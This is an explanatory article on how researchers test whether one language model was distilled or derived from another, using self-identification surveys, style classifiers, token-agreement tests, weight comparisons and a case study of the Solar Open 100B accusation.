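Claude gives other names mainly when the question is in Chinese. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a survey from March 2026, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT in reply to one Chinese question and DeepSeek in reply to another. In June users reported that Claude Opus 4.8 called itself Qwen. *Did Claude Opus 4.8 distill Alibaba's Qwen?* argued that the cause was contamination, because Qwen's text is common on the Chinese internet and the answer varied from user to user between Qwen, DeepSeek and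 Claude. A dishonest reseller could also have been passing off a cheaper model as Claude. Resellers cannot explain every case, since *Who do LLMs self-identify as*, a larger survey from mid-2026, found about the same rate of wrong names on Anthropic's own API as on Amazon's service.

The same survey found an OpenAI model calling itself Google Assistant in French and a Google model calling itself GPT-4o in Japanese. Nobody has traced the name to particular training data in any of these cases. Contamination is the best guess for the American models, partly because nobody has produced other evidence, such as suspicious traffic, that their makers distilled the rival models.

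### How often models give the wrong name

Li and colleagues tested 27 models in 2024 and found that seven (26%) misidentified themselves. Because the models' outputs differed, the researchers concluded that the models were making the names up and that nobody had copied. Comparing outputs can show that a model is not a renamed ChatGPT, but it cannot rule out that the developer trained it on ChatGPT answers, because a model that learns from several sources will not closely match any one of them.

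Later surveys found the problem in a growing share of models, probably in part because the testers asked more questions. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models named another developer. The March 2026 survey asked 102 models 56 questions each, and 38 gave a rival's name at least once. The mid-2026 survey asked 190 models eight short questions in eight languages, five times each. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once in 320 answers, but the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers.

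A high rate is much rarer. In the March survey, DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale gave a rival's name most often, 77% of the time, followed by Kimi K2.5 at 39%, Step 3.5 Flash at 27%, Mercury 2 at 23% and the older DeepSeek V3 at 16%. Four of these five models come from DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun, which the American agencies accused of distillation six months later. The overlap is suggestive, but the agencies also accused Alibaba, and several of its Qwen models gave wrong names only in Chinese.

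It also matters whether a model always gives the same wrong name. When Kimi K2 and K2.5 gave a wrong name in the mid-2026 survey, it was Claude 95% to 100% of the time. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers, but those answers included more than a dozen different names, which looks more like a model without a settled name than one imitating a teacher.

*STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) questioned models indirectly, for example by asking a model to complete the label on a future museum exhibit about itself. Across 16 models, the share of conversations with a direct false claim ranged from 0 to 82%. Indirect questions get past a rehearsed answer, but role-play also encourages a model to make one up. Gemini models asked the questions and judged the replies. Krishna and Jain found inconsistencies in the judging and describe their results as correlational.

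### Does "I am Claude" point to extracted reasoning?

Lambert attributes Chinese models' claims to be Claude to supervised fine-tuning. A student model that learns to predict a teacher's text word by word also learns clusters of words that recur in it, including the teacher's name. He thinks this text consists of reasoning that labs extracted from the API against Anthropic's intentions. He argues that without the reasoning, the data would be very hard to train on and would probably not lead models to say "I'm Claude".

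The evidence for the fine-tuning part is good. Contamination alone should mostly produce the answer "ChatGPT", since nearly all the base models in the July experiment named GPT more than any other rival. Kimi's steady preference for Claude therefore needs a further cause, most obviously Claude-like text in post-training. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who ran similar tests on K3, also tested a Qwen model and a GPT model 48 times each and got no Claude answers, although their makers train on much the same web text. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the Qwen 3.5 base models already call themselves Qwen quite often, so Alibaba may simply have taught its models their name early and well.

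Lambert's point about reasoning does not hold up as well. In the July experiment, ordinary answers were enough to make a model call itself Claude. A lab could get such answers from Claude directly, from a collection of transcripts, or from another company's model that imitates Claude. Observers also disagree about K3's reasoning. Greenblatt found its style closer to that of OpenAI's models, while a user quoted in Zvi's *On Kimi K3* thought it followed Claude's pattern. Statistical tests on a model's answers are a more careful way to examine such resemblances than asking the model its name.

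### What makes the test informative

The result can be unstable, as it was in K3's first days. On July 17 the persona researchers asked K3, without a system prompt, who it was, and it answered Claude in four of ten runs. A user quoted by Zvi put the rate at one in ten. Greenblatt found that most of the Claude answers came from one wording of the question. By July 20 the persona researchers got none in 40 attempts and suspected that Moonshot had changed something on its servers.

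A model that never gives a rival's name is almost no evidence of independence, since a lab can train a wrong name away or mask it with a system prompt. Krishna and Jain's wrong-name rate for Kimi fell from 61% in K2.5 to 11% in K2.6, which could as easily reflect training the model to name itself correctly as a change in its other training data. Labs have had particular reason to remove "ChatGPT", because that mistake has been a well-known embarrassment since DeepSeek V3. In the K3 reasoning Greenblatt saw, reminders not to claim OpenAI as its maker appeared three times as often as reminders about Anthropic.

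A useful test is to ask the model what it is hundreds of times, in several wordings, with no system prompt and through a provider that adds no hidden text. The mid-2026 survey checked for hidden text by sending a one-word prompt and looking at how many tokens the provider reported. Leading questions such as "Are you Claude?" need a control that uses invented names, because some models say yes to any name. Asking in several languages also helps. A wrong name that appears only in a language the developer neglected suggests web text and thin post-training, but these are a weaker explanation for one that persists in English, where errors are rarest. The best comparison is between the base model and the finished assistant, if the lab has published both. If the base model already prefers the rival's name, contamination of its pretraining data may be enough to explain it. If the preference appears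 only after post-training, the rival's text probably entered at that stage.

Any likelihood ratio here is a judgement, because nobody has run these tests on a large set of models whose training data is known. Suppose 80% of models post-trained on a rival's text give a wrong name at least once in a few hundred answers, and 50% of other models do. The ratio is then 1.6, so one screenshot should barely change anyone's estimate. A steady claim to be Claude, in English and under the conditions above, might have a ratio of 5 to 10. A steady claim to be ChatGPT might have a ratio of only 2 or 3, because ChatGPT is the default guess.

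If the odds were even beforehand, a likelihood ratio of 5 would make it 83% likely that Claude's text was used in the model's post-training. A model's giving Claude's name is weaker evidence that the lab took the text through false accounts, since the model could also have picked up the name from purchased transcripts or another lab's open model.

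## Can a model's answers show which model taught it?

A developer can train a distilled model to give its own name, but the model's vocabulary, the layout of its answers and the probabilities it gives to possible next words may still resemble its teacher's. Researchers test for this resemblance mainly by training a classifier to recognise each model's writing style, counting how often two models choose the same next word, or measuring how far a model's probabilities have moved toward a suspected teacher's since an earlier version. These tests can be very accurate in the laboratory, but results on disputed models are much easier to misread, and the press misread a 2025 figure about DeepSeek-R1.

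### Why a student writes like its teacher

In supervised fine-tuning, the student model receives a prompt and the teacher's answer, and training adjusts the student's weights until it gives the words of that answer a higher probability. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, or average negative log-likelihood per token:

ℓ(x, y) = −(1/n) × [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)]

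Here x is the prompt, y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the answer, and p is the probability the model gives each token based on the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss is 0.69 if the model gives every token a 50% chance and 0.22 if it gives every token an 80% chance.

The formula treats every token alike. If the teacher always opens its answers the same way, the student gets a lower loss by doing so too, even when other openings would be equally good. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted such habits in 200 answers from each of several models to mathematics problems. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B used numbered "Step" headings in all 200. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "Let's solve this step by step" in 66, and QwQ-32B-Preview, an Alibaba model, wrote "I've got this problem" in 35. These phrases don't help solve the problems, but a student trained on the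 answers learns them along with the mathematics.

Habits like these make models easy to tell apart. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on the outputs of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. They report that it identified the correct source of 97.1% of new texts, and that the models differed mainly in how often they used particular words.

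*Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Tong and Chen, 2026) argues that a student model inherits its teacher's behavior on the subjects covered by the distilled data and on similar ones, but that this inheritance is weaker and less stable elsewhere. A tester who asks about poetry may therefore fail to detect a teacher that supplied only programming answers.

### What Copyleaks's 74.2% figure measured

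The best-known result of this kind comes from *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Bitton, Bitton and Nisan, 2025), published in March 2025 by researchers at Copyleaks, a company that makes AI-detection software. They trained three classifiers with different designs on English texts from four families of models: Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's. They accepted a label only if all three classifiers agreed. On 200,000 new texts from the same families, the classifiers failed to agree about 1% of the time. When they did agree, they were right 99.9% of the time.

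The researchers then gave 13,000 prompts to each of four models from outside those families and classified the answers.

| Model | Labelled OpenAI | Labelled Llama | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.2% | almost none | 25.7% |
| Mixtral (Mistral) | 26% | 8.8% | 65% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | under 1% | under 1% | 99.3% |
| Grok-1 (xAI) | none | none | 100% |

Digital Journal asked whether R1 had trained on OpenAI's model and answered "yes". Fudzilla reported that DeepSeek's claims of a cheap new training method might have misled the market, and took Phi-4's lack of a match as confirmation that Microsoft had developed it independently. Bitton and colleagues wrote more cautiously that the similarity raises questions about its causes. The 74.2% is Copyleaks's own measurement. OpenAI's separate accusations against DeepSeek rest mostly on account activity.

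The label "OpenAI" meant only that all three classifiers found OpenAI's the closest match among the four model families they could choose from. They had no category for DeepSeek, Qwen or any other Chinese model. When Sun and colleagues did include DeepSeek as a category, their classifier could separate DeepSeek's texts from ChatGPT's, so the two styles are similar but distinguishable.

The tiny error rate does not apply to R1 either, because Bitton and colleagues measured it on texts that came from one of the four families. Any label the classifiers give to a model from elsewhere is wrong about who wrote the text, so the relevant rate is how often they label a model's answers as OpenAI's when it never trained on OpenAI's text. Four models are too few to establish that rate, and two of them are poor comparisons. One is Phi-4, which Microsoft trained partly on text from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Rawat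 and colleagues cite the Phi models as examples of distillation, yet the classifiers almost never labelled Phi-4's answers as OpenAI's. The test therefore failed to detect a model known to have trained on OpenAI's text, and Fudzilla's conclusion about Phi-4 was wrong. The other is Grok-1. The researchers ran the version xAI released openly in March 2024, which was the raw pre-trained model without the tuning behind xAI's own chatbot, so it was unlikely to write like ChatGPT even if it had trained on ChatGPT's text.

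R1's score needs an explanation because it is nearly three times Mixtral's. DeepSeek may have fine-tuned on OpenAI's answers. R1 may also have picked up the style through contamination, which DeepSeek acknowledged in *Nature* for V3, the model R1 was built on. The score is modest evidence that OpenAI's text got into R1 somehow, but it does not show whether DeepSeek obtained that text through its own accounts.

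### How easily a style changes

A lab that wants to hide its teacher model can rewrite the teacher's answers before training on them. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (October 2026), Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues measured how much identifying information survives this rewriting. They collected answers from eight models of different families and trained classifiers to identify the source. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

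The classifier that combined all the researchers' measures was right 81% of the time on unaltered answers. Accuracy dropped to 67% when the researchers cut words from the beginning and end of each answer and removed the formatting, capital letters and punctuation. It was 72% when they instead had a model paraphrase the whole answer, and 56% when they did both. Features such as answer length, headings and lists lost the most accuracy, while word choice lost less.

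So editing weakens the fingerprint without erasing it, at least in the edited text itself. Modarres and colleagues did not train new models on the edited answers, and a student would probably show a fainter trace than the text it learned from. They also tested their classifier on three students that developers had openly distilled from larger models. It told student from teacher 75%, 78% and 99.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

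A model's style also changes with the conversation it is in. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write the first four replies of a conversation and a different model write the rest. When a DeepSeek model wrote all the replies itself, a classifier recognised it as "not Claude Sonnet" 97% of the time. When DeepSeek took over from Claude Sonnet, the rate fell to 72%. For Claude Haiku, a cheaper model from Anthropic, it fell from 87% to 54%. The later model was imitating the style of the earlier replies. When Tian had those replies rewritten in a third model's style, the later model's style shifted toward the third model's, and the influence was still there six turns later.

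People often collect a suspect model's answers from real use, where the model may be imitating text that another model wrote earlier in the conversation. If Claude began a coding session and Kimi finished it, Kimi's part may sound like Claude regardless of what Moonshot trained Kimi on. Testers should therefore take every sample from a fresh conversation, with no examples or instructions that another model wrote.

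### Testing whether one model descends from another

A classifier compares a text with the typical styles of a few known models. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compare two models directly. They wanted to catch companies that download somebody else's model, fine-tune it a little and present it as their own.

They send the same short random prompts to the suspect, which they call g, and to the alleged parent, f, and record the single most likely next token from each. They avoid prompts with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to", because nearly every model would give the same word. The similarity of the two models is the share of prompts on which they agree:

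μ = (1/T) × (number of prompts on which f and g give the same token)

T is the number of prompts. The share means little by itself, since models trained on much the same internet text often agree. In one of the researchers' collections, the most similar pair of pre-trained models gave the same token on 64% of the prompts. The researchers therefore also measure how often the suspect agrees with each of several control models, which resemble the alleged parent in purpose but cannot be the suspect's ancestors. They flag the suspect as derived from the alleged parent only if the two agree significantly more often than the suspect agrees with any control.

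For each control i they run a z-test, which divides the difference between the two shares by the amount that chance would typically produce. In its standard form,

z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2p(1 − p)/T)

where p is the average of the two shares. Suppose a suspect agrees with its alleged parent on 50% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 45%. Then z is 3.9, and chance would produce such a gap about once in 20,000 tries. With only 100 prompts the same gap gives a z of 0.7, which chance would produce about one time in four. Because each extra control is another opportunity for a fluke, the researchers also tighten the threshold. With ten controls, the smallest of the ten p-values has to be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05.

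They tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Using 3,000 prompts, the test correctly named the parent of 90% to 95% of the models it flagged as descendants (precision) and caught 80% to 90% of all actual descendants (recall).

In the larger collection, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. A larger sample picks up fainter similarities, some of which come from shared training data or a shared purpose, so a statistically significant similarity does not by itself show that one model taught the other.

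The choice of controls matters even more. With four controls picked at random, precision was 55% in a collection of general-purpose models and below 10% in a more varied one that included medical and programming models. Two programming models agree with each other more than either does with a general chatbot, so if the controls are all chatbots, one programming model will look like the other's parent. A claim that a Chinese coding model is unusually close to Claude therefore needs a comparison with other strong coding models as well.

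The result also does not apply directly to distillation. Nikolić and colleagues tested models that developers had made by altering another model's weights. The largest had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the models in the 2026 disputes. Huang and colleagues say that fingerprinting methods of this type are largely ineffective at detecting distillation, because they are designed to find direct descent from a known base model and do not reliably capture the behavior that a student inherits from a particular teacher. A test of this kind might help investigate a lab suspected of running stolen weights.

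### Why precision falls when copies are rare

Most of the models in Nikolić and colleagues' collections were descendants of other models: 383 of the 531 in the larger one. In a group with few copies, the same test would be wrong far more often. If r is the test's recall, f the share of independent models that it wrongly flags, and b the share of copies in the group, then

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

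Suppose that a test catches 85% of copies and wrongly flags 5% of independent models, and somebody runs it on 2,000 models.

| Share of copies | Copies flagged | Independent models flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 850 | 50 | 94% |
| 10% | 170 | 90 | 65% |
| 1% | 17 | 99 | 15% |

The test's likelihood ratio is 17 in every row (85 divided by 5), but when copies make up 1% of the group, most of the flagged models are independent. To reach 90% precision in that group, the test could flag no more than about one in a thousand independent models. An advertised precision of 95% is therefore little help in judging a particular accusation until one knows how common that kind of copying is. For a common kind, such as training on some of a competitor's text, a match would be right more often, but an observer would learn less from it because they already expected copying.

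Testing a model against many possible parents creates a similar problem, because each comparison can produce a false match. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, deal with this by naming a set of possible ancestors. They measure the distance between the suspect and every candidate, and test whether all the candidates are about equally far away. If one is significantly closer than the rest, they move it into the set and test the remainder again, and they stop when nothing stands out. They prove that, with enough prompts, the procedure meets the guarantee

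Pr(M* ⊆ M̂) ≥ 1 − α

where M* is the group of true ancestors among the candidates, M̂ is the set that the procedure returns, and α is the error rate that the tester will accept. On 455 models from Hugging Face with α at 5%, the set contained both true ancestors 96% of the time when there were two among 50 candidates. It held 2.1 models on average, so it rarely named an unrelated one. Methods that judged each candidate separately collected more and more false matches as the list grew.

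The formula limits the risk of missing an ancestor. An accused lab cares more about the risk of wrongly naming a model as an ancestor, and the evidence on that risk is that the sets are small on average. Qiu and colleagues, like Nikolić and colleagues, defined ancestry as light modification of an existing model, so their guarantee does not cover students that learned only from a teacher's answers.

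### Comparing a student with its own predecessor

Rawat and colleagues tried to detect distillation itself. The obvious method, which picks the possible teacher whose texts get the highest probability from the student, was right for only 2 of 19 students in their controlled experiments. It works poorly because some teachers write text that any model can easily predict.

They got much better results by comparing the student with a reference model, ideally an earlier version of the same model from before the suspected distillation. Using the loss ℓ defined above, each answer y from a candidate teacher gets the score

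score = ℓ_R(x, y) − ℓ_S(x, y)

where R is the reference and S the student. The score is high if the student predicts this teacher's text much better than its predecessor did. Suppose that the loss on one teacher's answers is 0.90 for the reference and 0.60 for the student, while for another teacher it is 0.55 and 0.50. The student finds the second teacher's text easier, but it has improved by 0.30 on the first teacher's and by only 0.05 on the second's. The first is the likelier teacher.

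To test this, the researchers fine-tuned four small models on about a thousand answers each from one of three teachers, and kept the 19 students that had improved. The method picked the true teacher from four candidates in all 19 cases, although the test prompts differed from the training prompts. It also ranked DeepSeek's R1 first among ten candidates for seven models made by other people. DeepSeek had openly distilled six of these, all small, from R1, and another group had trained the seventh on R1's answers.

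These results depended on having the right reference. When a student had started from an instruction-tuned Llama model, which already behaved as an assistant, and the researchers used the raw pre-trained version as the reference, their accuracy at identifying GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher fell from 100% to zero. An instruction-tuned model from the previous Llama generation worked perfectly as the reference. The tester also has to be able to read the probabilities that the student gives to a supplied text, which is easy for an open-weight model but not possible through many APIs. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) likewise presents a test designed for cases in which the student's weights are public and the teacher is available through an API.

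Another condition, access to the teacher's reasoning, is harder to meet in the current disputes. The method relies most on that text. When Rawat and colleagues hid R1's reasoning and kept only its final answers, they did not identify R1 as the teacher of any student. American companies hide their models' full reasoning, so outsiders who suspect that a lab distilled Claude or GPT would lack it.

So far the tester knows that there was a teacher and only has to identify it, but in a real dispute there may have been none. To account for this, the researchers measure the gap between the top two candidates' average scores. They report distillation only if the gap is significantly above a threshold on two separate sets of prompts and both sets point to the same teacher.

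This version was less reliable. It detected 13 of the 19 students, including all 12 whose teachers wrote out their reasoning but only one of the seven that had learned from Llama. To check for false alarms, the researchers removed the true teacher from the list of candidates. The method produced no false alarms in 19 tries when its threshold had been set using other students of the same teacher. Without calibration on that teacher, it wrongly identified another model as the teacher in 5 of 19 tries. The likelihood ratio is then 13 to 5, or 2.6, which is weak evidence. Zero false alarms in 19 tries is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%. To rely on the test, an investigator would first have to distil several small models from the suspected teacher and calibrate on them.

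### QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to three models whose teachers are unknown. One of the paper's six researchers, Bob Rotsted, works at OpenAI, which was also among the donors that supported the work. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distillation, so it has an interest in the results. But the team published its code, called these results preliminary, and included one that is awkward for OpenAI.

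The clearest finding concerned QwQ-32B, which Alibaba released in March 2025. The researchers used Alibaba's November 2024 preview of the model as the reference. R1, released in January 2025, came out well ahead of the other candidate teachers on both sets of prompts. The good reference and the timing of R1's release make it plausible that Alibaba trained QwQ-32B on R1's answers. This would have broken no rule, because DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that allows distillation.

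For R1 itself, OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top, but the reference was much weaker. It was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a far smaller pre-trained model from about a year earlier, so the comparison covers everything DeepSeek changed in that year, including pre-training V3 on web pages that contained OpenAI's answers. Using a raw model as the reference for a finished assistant had also failed in the Llama experiment.

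o1 uses unusually many characters outside the basic English set, such as special dashes and symbols, which gave the researchers a second clue. They replaced these characters with plain codes and measured how much harder the text became for a model to predict, again relative to its reference. The effect was between 0.057 and 0.073 for four students that they had deliberately trained on o1's answers. It was at most 0.037 for nine Llama and Gemma models with no known link to o1, and 0.937 for R1.

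The figure is about 13 times that of any known student, which suggests that something besides teaching contributed, probably the choice of reference model. For GPT-OSS-120B, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, the effect was 0.83 with the 2019 model GPT-2 XL as the reference but only 0.32 with a smaller GPT-OSS model. The researchers treat this measure as a cue rather than standalone evidence. Still, it gives some support to the old suspicion that R1 was exposed to text from o1, which the American agencies' advisory left out of its list of teachers.

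The method ranked R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview as the most likely teachers of GPT-OSS, which, taken literally, would mean that OpenAI had distilled Chinese models. The researchers consider this finding highly uncertain because no suitable earlier version of GPT-OSS exists. They suggest that GPT-OSS may have learned from o1, that R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview may also have been influenced by o1, and that o1 itself ranked low because its full reasoning is hidden. If so, the three models resemble each other because they share a source, not because one taught another. A Chinese model could resemble Claude for the same reason.

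### What a match leaves open

Rawat and colleagues assumed that each student had a single teacher, whose answers it trained on in the last stage of training. But labs can combine answers from several models, use them at several stages, and have one model rewrite another's text. The researchers did not test such mixtures and say they do not know whether their method would identify the model that wrote the text or the one that rewrote it.

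A lab's model can also pick up Claude's habits from another lab's open-weight model. A test may then correctly find a resemblance to Claude, but an accusation that the lab distilled Claude would still be wrong. Contamination from Claude's answers on the web can have a similar effect. Comparing the model with a version from shortly before the suspected distillation removes some of that effect, because both versions will usually have been trained on much the same web text. But if the lab trained both versions on Claude's answers, the change between them will understate Claude's influence.

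These problems also apply to the disputed models of 2026. In August a study found the reasoning of Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM-5.2 unusually close to a Claude model's, but it states that this proves nothing.

A negative result is also inconclusive, because a lab may have used the teacher model only to grade answers or clean up data. It may also have paraphrased the teacher's text, or trained for long enough on its own model's attempts that the borrowed style faded.

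Correctly identifying a model's teacher gives almost no information about how much the teacher contributed. Rawat and colleagues could identify a small model's teacher after the model had trained on just 32 of the teacher's answers, and they were equally successful whether the student had gained a lot or very little. On a standard set of school mathematics problems, answers from GPT-OSS-120B raised one student's score from 38% to 53%, while answers from Llama raised another's from 67.3% to 68.7%, and the method identified the right teacher in both cases.

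## Can a model's weights show that it was built from another?

A model's answers can at best suggest which other model's outputs it was trained on. Researchers who have both models' weights can very reliably test a different accusation, that a lab took somebody else's finished model, trained it further and presented the result as its own. They still need a method that suits the question. In January 2026 the head of a South Korean company accused a competitor of this on the basis of a badly chosen comparison, and apologised two days later.

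### Why unrelated models have unrelated weights

A model's weights start as random numbers, which the developer's software generates from a short number called a seed. Training then adjusts them in many small steps. Two developers who start from different seeds will finish with different weights even if they use the same code and text, because a network can perform the same calculation in a vast number of ways. For example, each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, each of which does a small calculation and passes on the result. The order of these units doesn't affect the output, so unit 12 in one model may do the job that unit 3,000 does in another.

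Researchers often compare two lists of weights, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

The result is 1 if the lists are proportional. It is close to 0 if they are long, unrelated, and contain positive and negative numbers in about equal measure, as most of a model's weights do.

*HuRef* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared other models of the same size with Meta's LLaMA-7B. Four separately trained models had similarities between 0.003 and 0.015. Ten models built from LLaMA-7B, including one with extensive further training in Chinese, scored between 0.995 and 0.999. Fine-tuning changes so little because it starts from the finished weights, and developers use small steps so that the model keeps what it has learned. The researchers also fine-tuned a copy while penalising any resemblance to the original. As the similarity dropped, the model's scores on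 standard tests fell to the level of random guessing.

A model's random starting weights leave a trace. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed 10,000 sequences of random tokens to untrained models. With one random seed, a model of 1.2 billion weights predicted the same next token, out of about 50,000, for 4% to 6% of the sequences. With another seed, it favoured a different token, which it predicted for 5% to 10% of them. The researchers report that these biases persist through training and let them distinguish two models that differ only in their seed.

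### A statistical test for a shared start

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), presented at the ICML machine-learning conference, turned these facts into a formal test. Its null hypothesis, the assumption the test can reject, is that the two models were trained from separate random starting weights.

The test exploits the arbitrary order of the hidden units. If model A had its own random start, the order of its units has nothing to do with the order in model B, so shuffling A's units should make A neither more nor less similar to B on average. If A is a fine-tuned copy of B, then unit 12 of A descends from unit 12 of B, and shuffling makes the files less alike. The researchers therefore measure how similar A is to B, repeat the measurement for T shuffled copies of A, and count the number k of shuffled copies that are at least as similar to B as the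 real A is. In its standard form, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (T + 1)

With 99 shuffles, a copy gets a p-value of 0.01, the lowest possible, while an independent model's p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0.01 to 1. Because thousands of shuffles would take a lot of computing, the researchers devised a faster version that can produce far smaller p-values. An algorithm pairs each unit of A with a similar unit of B, and the researchers then check whether the pairs come in the same order in both models.

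The researchers tried the test on 21 models with the same design as Meta's Llama 7B. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 shared the same starting weights, and the test detected all 69. For fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, the faster version of the test gave p-values too small for the software to represent. One of these was Llemma, a mathematics model trained further on an amount of text equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's original pre-training. For four models with different starting weights from Llama 2's, the p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.88.

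Unlike the tests on answers, Zhu and colleagues' test needs no control models, because under their assumptions the p-value is valid whatever text the models learned from. They checked this by training two models of the same design on the same data, with different random starts and data order, and the p-values were spread out as chance would predict. Comparing the models' output probabilities worked much worse. By that measure, Meta's programming model Code Llama was further from its own parent, Llama 2, than two separately trained models were from each other.

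Under the test's null hypothesis, a model trained from a fresh random start entirely on Claude's answers would count as independent of Claude. Passing the test therefore does not clear a lab accused of distillation. A low p-value also does not show which model came first, or whether both were built from a third.

### Hiding a copy

Someone who wants to disguise a copied model does not have to retrain it. Shuffling the hidden units leaves every answer unchanged but destroys the cosine similarity, and it also defeats the basic version of Zhu and colleagues' test. Zeng and colleagues describe a subtler trick. Part of a language model works out how much each word should influence the others by multiplying two tables of weights, Q and K. A thief can multiply Q by any invertible table C and adjust K to compensate:

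(QC)(KC⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = QCC⁻¹Kᵀ = QKᵀ

All the numbers in Q and K are now different, but their product is the same, and the model uses only the product. HuRef therefore compares such products instead of the weights.

*REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares two models by giving both the same 200 questions and recording the activity of a layer for each question. The researchers work out which questions produce similar activity in each model, then compare the two patterns. The order of the hidden units does not affect the comparison. The similarity averaged 0.96 between Llama 2 and models built from it, and 0.24 between Llama 2 and unrelated models.

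They also measured how well each method holds up as developers train a copy of Llama 2 on more text.

| Model made from Llama 2 7B | Further training, in tokens | Plain cosine of weights | HuRef | REEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance | 5 million | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 0.025 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 | 13 billion | 0.013 | 0.500 | 0.997 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.010 | 0.226 | 0.996 |

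The sharp drop in the plain cosine is hard to reconcile with the 0.997 that Zeng and colleagues reported for an earlier Chinese LLaMA. Vocabulary changes may explain part of the drop. Adding words makes one of the model's tables longer, so a program that compares the two files number by number may compare the wrong entries. HuRef's score of 0.226 for Llemma is low but still suggests a relationship, because its scores for unrelated models were 0.03 or less.

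Other researchers found the opposite ranking, with HuRef ahead of REEF. *SELF* (2025) tested both on a benchmark of 65 models from seven lineages, where HuRef was right 98.3% of the time and REEF 89.4%. With the threshold set so that only 1% of unrelated pairs raised a false alarm, HuRef caught 88.8% of the related pairs, REEF caught 62.7%, and SELF, the paper's own method, caught 97.9%. All three missed a model whose makers had blended in only a small share of another model's weights. In *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026), an adapted version of HuRef perfectly separated related from unrelated models on 29 pairs, while REEF did not.

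Zhu and colleagues found transformations that evade HuRef and designed a second test to resist them. It compares two sets of measurements on the same hidden units. Any shuffling of the units that preserves the model's answers should rearrange both sets in the same way. The test's p-value was close to zero for every related pair of models and spread evenly between 0 and 1 for 141 unrelated pairs. It stayed close to zero when they retrained individual layers from scratch. They could also identify which Llama 3.1 layers Meta had kept when it made the smaller Llama 3.2 models. However, they have not proved that this test's p-values are exact.

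Companies can now run such checks with free software. Cisco's *model provenance kit* combines five measurements of the weights into one score. On 111 pairs, it achieved 96.4% accuracy, 98.1% precision and 94.6% recall, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). These figures imply one false match among 56 unrelated pairs, a sample small enough that the true false-alarm rate could be nearly 10%.

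In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues at Cisco (2026) treat a high similarity score as evidence, not proof, and require official documents, verified checkpoints or authoritative outside analysis before they label one model as another's descendant. They tested the kit on Nvidia's Nemotron models, some of which started from Alibaba's Qwen weights, according to Nvidia's documentation. Qwen models made up 20.9% of the closest matches to the Qwen-based Nemotrons, compared with 12.0% of the catalogue, and none of the closest matches to Nemotrons that started from Meta's Llama. Chang and colleagues count formal distillation as descent, but Zhu and colleagues do not, so the two teams could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether one model derives from another.

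### The accusation against Solar Open 100B

In 2025 and 2026, the South Korean government was funding five teams to build AI models from scratch. One of them, Upstage, had built Solar Open 100B, which has 100 billion weights. On January 1, 2026, Ko Seokhyun, the chief executive of the start-up Sionic AI, publicly claimed that Solar was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, he reported 96.8% similarity between parts of the two models' normalisation weights. The government was about to eliminate one of the five teams, and Solar would have broken the project's rules if he had been right.

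Normalisation weights rescale the signals that pass between a model's layers. They normally start at 1 and stay mostly positive, and this is why Ko's comparison failed. Suppose that two unrelated models each have a list of 4,096 such weights, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of 0.2. Because the lists are unrelated, the average product of paired entries is about 1 × 1 = 1. The average square within each list is 1² + 0.2² = 1.04. The cosine is therefore about

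1 / 1.04 = 0.96

even though neither list contains any information about the other. A standard deviation of 0.18 would give Ko's 96.8%.

Subtracting each list's mean before comparing fixes this problem and turns the cosine into the ordinary correlation coefficient. For the two unrelated lists, the correlation is zero, give or take about 0.016. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, which withdrew the company's original conclusion, made this correction and added the comparisons that Ko had left out. INTELLECT-3's developers openly fine-tuned it from GLM-4.5-Air, and Phi-3.5-MoE is an unrelated model from Microsoft.

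| Pair | Relationship | Cosine | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | Fine-tuned copy | 1.00 | 1.00 |
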